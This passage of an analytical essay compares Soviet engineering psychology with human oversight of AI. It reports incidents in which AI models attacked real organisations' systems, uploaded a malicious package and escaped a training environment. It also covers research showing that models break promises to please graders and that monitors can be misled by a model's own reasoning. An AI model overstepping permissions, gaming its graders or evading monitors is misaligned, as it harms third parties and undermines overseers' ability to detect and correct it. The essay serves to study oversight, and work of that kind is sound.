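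For biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Two people are still a poor safeguard against a mistake that almost everybody overlooks. If two reviewers work independently and each has a 75% chance of catching a particular mistake, both will miss it about 6% of the time. If each has only an 8% chance, both will miss it about 85% of the time. These are the best and worst detection rates from the programming tasks, so they don't measure how well people compare faces.

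The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

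One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The unfinished standards could still require planted errors or regular drills, which would turn Article 14's general duties into requirements that inspectors can test.

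### Lepsky's subject-oriented ergonomics

The similarities between these studies and the Soviet ones do not prove influence. Dissanayake and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both take the problem from Bainbridge. Vladimir Lepsky of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow does have a direct connection to the Soviet work. He wrote with Zinchenko in 1976 and still cites the 1971 paper on the active operator. In *Philosophical and Methodological Foundations for the Formation of Subject-Oriented Ergonomics of Digital Transformations* (2024), he proposes that ergonomics should coordinate all work on the human side of digital technology, including AI.

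He divides the history of the field into three stages, borrowing a scheme from the philosopher V. S. Stepin.

1. Ergonomists studied one person working with one computing system. They described the person much as they would a technical device, with fixed goals and rules.
2. They began to treat the person as a subject, someone who communicates, reflects and forms their own view of the process. Lepsky places the active operator here, along with the idea that people and machines should adapt to each other.
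3. They should now study whole environments in which individuals, organisations, states and AI systems influence one another and change over time.

The third stage can help people who design oversight. The tutors' main problem was how the course used their comments, and a psychologist who studied only the tutor and the screen would have missed it. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point with a scheme in which one person corrects single outputs, developers watch how the system performs over weeks, and compliance officers enforce the rules. A radiologist can correct one bad scan report, for example, but somebody else has to notice if the AI is getting worse at reading scans.

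Lepsky's article is a philosophical programme with no experiments, and it doesn't say how to divide a task between a person and an AI system or how to tell whether oversight is working. Some of it is political. He writes that supranational bodies use AI for a "globalist project", and that Russia should lead a new technological era because it can't catch up in the present one. Ergonomists have a fair claim to a bigger role in AI, but he argues for this mainly by listing the strengths of his own field.

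Lomov, of the older school, saw only a worker and a tool, but Lepsky calls AI systems "pseudo-subjects" and counts them among the participants in the environment, along with people and institutions.

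## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Lomov could treat an automatic system as a tool because its designers had written the rules it followed. People who oversee AI in 2026 deal with systems that learned most of their behaviour in training, and some of these systems do work that their overseers could not do. The Soviet conclusions depended on what machines were like as well as on what people are like. They relied on five assumptions, which suited an autopilot fairly well:

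1. The machine follows rules its designers wrote.
2. A trained person can do the task.
3. One operator can follow events in time to act.
4. The machine's faults do not depend on who is watching.
5. The person is the better judge of an unforeseen situation.

### Instructions instead of rules

A simple autopilot holds its course because an engineer built a circuit that compares the actual heading with the set one. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, learns its behaviour in training. Developers first train it to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers choose the tasks and the grader, but they don't write the resulting behaviour. Afterwards, they and their users steer the model with written instructions, which it usually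 follows.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this steering failed. Each began as a test in which a Claude model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open, and nobody had specified which systems were off limits. The models got into real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and PyPI removed it within an hour.

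A false instruction could have misled a Soviet automatic system too. But the researchers also reran the Mythos 5 case from points near its harmful actions, adding a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The reminder worked much better when it was recent.

| Model's turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
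| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An autopilot applies a rule the same way on every cycle, but this instruction lost more than half its effect within three turns. Evidence about the surroundings had even less influence. When the researchers added signs at one decision point that the target was real, the model went from mentioning this possibility in about 11% of reruns to about 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. Only telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

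These reruns started in the middle of a session that had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often sessions go wrong. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

Faults in a trained model are also harder to trace. When the computer on the first crewed Soyuz T turned the spacecraft away from its station, the sequence of events was clear, and the designers changed the program before the next flight. Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 tends to explain away evidence and found no single cause.

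Anthropic did find a partial remedy by adding training exercises, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic had left early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because staff found the version without them more usable, and now considers that a mistake. Developers can therefore make a fault rarer without finding a rule that produced it.

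A pilot can learn from a manual what the autopilot does when a sensor fails, but the overseer of a language model can mostly learn how often the model behaved well in similar conditions. The overseer's picture of the system therefore has to consist more of rates and warning signs than of causes.

### Work the overseer could not do

Under the active operator principle, operators keep part of the control work, which makes sense only if they can do it. Many people who oversee AI could still do the job themselves, given time, whether that is marking an exam or writing a Python function. But an agent's task can require skills its overseer lacks. Mitchell and colleagues write that approving an agent's steps properly means assessing each one as an expert in the task. They cite evidence that even experienced programmers rely on agents too much when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

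An agent's work can also be too long for anyone to review in full. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can do most of the reviewing. The AI system writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by a fixed set of logical rules. In Gubinsky's terms, the checker's chance of catching an invalid step is close to 1. That chance doesn't fall as the proof gets longer, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the definitions and the theorem mean what they should, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

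Most tasks have no such checker because nobody can state exactly what counts as success. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, a long text or program often has no single correct answer. Software is an intermediate case. A checker can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but somebody has to write the specification. Programs with the silent defects found in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would still meet a formal specification that had the same gap as the supplied tests.

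Other tasks depend on facts that no proof contains. A proof checker could not have established whether a company had agreed to let Claude attack its systems. An agent's action can also do damage as soon as it runs, whereas a proof does no harm before it is checked.

Where a checker exists, the overseer's job changes from doing the task to stating it correctly. Soviet research on keeping pilots in practice is not much help with that, but it remains useful for the larger number of jobs in which the overseer may have to take over.

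### More events than one person can follow

Soviet engineering psychology arose partly because machines were fast, so speed alone does not make overseeing AI a new problem. But a pilot watched one aircraft, while the staff of an AI company may be responsible for millions of sessions. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of its models' work. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing each of those for one minute would take a person nearly 80 years of full-time work. One minute would also be too short, since the record of the Mythos 5 incident alone contains 1,881 actions.

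The people who designed the search still made decisions that affected what it found. Anthropic's earlier, hurried search had missed the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and was not found until August.

Stopping a system quickly is a separate problem from finding out that something is wrong. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment made contact with an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, gives the sequence:

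1. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
2. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later.
3. The automatic shutdown failed.
4. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI has since described stronger controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers isolated training environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to a Japanese news summary, Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Announces Safety Measures for AI in Development in Three Stages* (2026), training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if the system itself goes down, so a failure like September's should now stop the model's output.

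If a person had ordered such a halt when acknowledging the September alert, the run would have continued for at most about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Up to 15 of those minutes would have passed before the alert. The pilots in the Soviet flights also lost much of their time before they noticed anything, and a faster disconnect button would not have shortened that delay. Once the halt takes 35 seconds, OpenAI can gain far more by detecting trouble sooner than by speeding up the halt further.

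In one respect, AI is easier to control than an aircraft. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot still has to fly, but operators can stop a training job at any moment and lose only some computing time. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it did for a Soyuz crew, who might not have enough propellant to approach the station again. This advantage disappears when other systems depend on the AI running. If an AI system were balancing a power grid, someone would have to take over when it stopped, and the Soviet findings about late takeovers would apply again.

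### Errors that depend on the checker

A valve sticks just as often when an inspector is in the room. Gubinsky's method relies on this kind of indifference. In his formula for repeated checking, the probability that the final result is right is:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Here p is the chance that an attempt is right, a is the chance that the checker accepts a right result, and d is the chance that the checker catches a wrong one. A checker catches some kinds of error much more often than others, and d is an average over all of them. An analyst can therefore measure d once and keep using it only as long as the mix of errors stays the same.

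Suppose a checker catches 95% of obvious errors but only 20% of errors that look right, and accepts 98% of correct results. Developers then train an AI system to produce work that this checker accepts. Training removes most of the obvious errors, because the checker rejects them, but it also rewards errors that look right.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with an obvious error | 8% | 1% |
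| Attempts with an error that looks right | 2% | 5% |
| Right attempts (p) | 90% | 94% |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 80% | 32.5% |
| Attempts the checker rejects | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Errors in the accepted work | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The checker is as careful as before and the AI makes fewer errors, but the share of errors in the accepted work nearly doubles. A manager would see only that rejections had fallen by more than half. An analyst who kept the old d of 80% would predict an error rate of 1.3%, less than a third of the true rate. The algebra is still correct, but d now depends on how the developers trained the AI.

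A lower d is not always bad. If training had removed all the obvious errors and left the others at 2%, d would fall to 20%, but the error rate in accepted work would also fall, to 1.6%. The danger comes from errors that become more common because the checker accepts them.

There is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They wanted to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does what it expects the grader to reward. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to separate the two aims:

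1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies a task that required a restricted tool, after the model had promised a supervisor not to use it.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that late in the run, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier stage the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

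The researchers tested their method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained one version of an open model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. It also gave a much larger gap for a model that other researchers had trained to get high scores by cheating.

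The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model would break a promise. Højmark and colleagues also did not measure how many errors a checker misses. But they count a monitor of deployed AI as a kind of grader, and if a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about graders, we can't assume that d stays fixed. Their result supports the direction of the change in the invented example, but not its size.

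Anthropic found a more direct case of a check that depended on the worker. One of its AI monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as true the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it had the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. In another incident, however, the monitor caught the harm only because the model's written reasoning identified it. The worker's explanation can therefore help or mislead a checker, so it is probably best to check both with and without it.

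People do something like this too, as when a supervisor aims only to complete a checklist. In this respect, a trained model resembles Lomov's operator more than his automatic system. An employer can still measure d, but must keep measuring it. Planted errors show only how well a checker catches the kinds of error that were planted. A thorough second review of a random sample of accepted work would show more, provided its verdicts did not feed back into training.

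### What a good test result is worth

Kotik measured how quickly pilots found a failed instrument using his warning light, and could expect the light to work the same way on the next flight. An AI developer has less reason to expect a model to behave in use as it did in testing. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that pursues the grader's approval may do very well in safety tests, so a good score does not distinguish it from a model that behaves well for the right reasons.

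Anthropic had a related difficulty when it reran its incidents in simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The tests therefore don't show what these models would do in a real system that they mistook for a simulation. Anthropic's pre-release audits had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

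Outsiders usually see only what a company publishes, a milder form of the secrecy around the Soviet research. But for these incidents, Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as a goal but concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Chernobyl shows that an established industry can also run a reactor on a bad safety argument. But the Soviet engineers who found the rod effect in 1983 could measure it,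 and it stayed the same until someone changed the rods.

### Who is the better judge of a surprise?

Soviet designers kept people in the control loop mainly to handle situations that no programme covered. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was such a situation, and the models misjudged it. One research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, then wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica.

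The same models did much better without the history of the task. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. But the copies had the same abilities, so lack of ability doesn't explain the error. The model had committed to a plan and kept interpreting new evidence to fit it.

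People do this too. The Chernobyl crew continued a test after its conditions had plainly changed, and Kostin described operators who try not to notice a problem. A fresh observer, whether a person or a second AI system, may therefore be a better judge than the one who made the plan. But a second copy of the same model may share other errors with the first, just as two pilots taught by the same instructor may make the same mistakes.

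Anthropic's researchers also got it wrong at first. In July they attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. By September, after further experiments, they thought they had relied too much on those descriptions. Unlike an operator in an emergency, they had weeks to reconsider while no harm was under way.

People have a clearer advantage in knowing what others have permitted. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had. An overseer could have found this out by telephone before the attack.

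People can also notice a kind of failure that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new failures that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

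An AI model, like its overseer, can stop a task. In the fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test set-up blocked the command. In reruns of another incident, the researchers gave the model a permitted way to end an impossible task, and it used this every time within four turns of finding its target switched off. A working way to give up is an easy safeguard to add, and it does not require a person to notice the problem first.

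### Had Golikov and Kostin already allowed for this?

Golikov and Kostin described unpredictable machines long before language models. In Golikov's man-machine complexes, systems affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands, and Kostin explained how a diagnostic program could reject healthy equipment. Soviet psychologists therefore studied more than simple, predictable automatic systems. This supports applying some of their advice to AI, such as looking for unforeseen situations after a system enters service, as OpenAI's staff did.

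The comparison holds less well for the other assumptions. Golikov assigns unforeseen situations to the operator because only the operator can directly observe them as they develop. The operator must therefore be able to keep up with events and understand the work well enough to take it over. An overseer responsible for millions of records cannot keep up, and one whose agent works beyond their own skills cannot take over.

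Golikov wanted designers to build intelligent support systems to forecast the state of the complex and recommend what to do. AI monitors are a version of this idea, and the volume of work makes them necessary. But unlike a forecast of a spacecraft's temperature, a monitor's verdicts can change the behaviour they assess if developers train the model on them. The unpredictability that Golikov and Kostin described came from physical processes and fixed programs, and their theory does not cover machines whose faults adapt to inspection.

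Golikov seems to have recognised that his theory had limits. At the end of the same 2007 chapter, he mentioned artificial intelligence and robots that would develop and reproduce by themselves. He wrote that the problems these technologies raised would need new theory and new practical methods.
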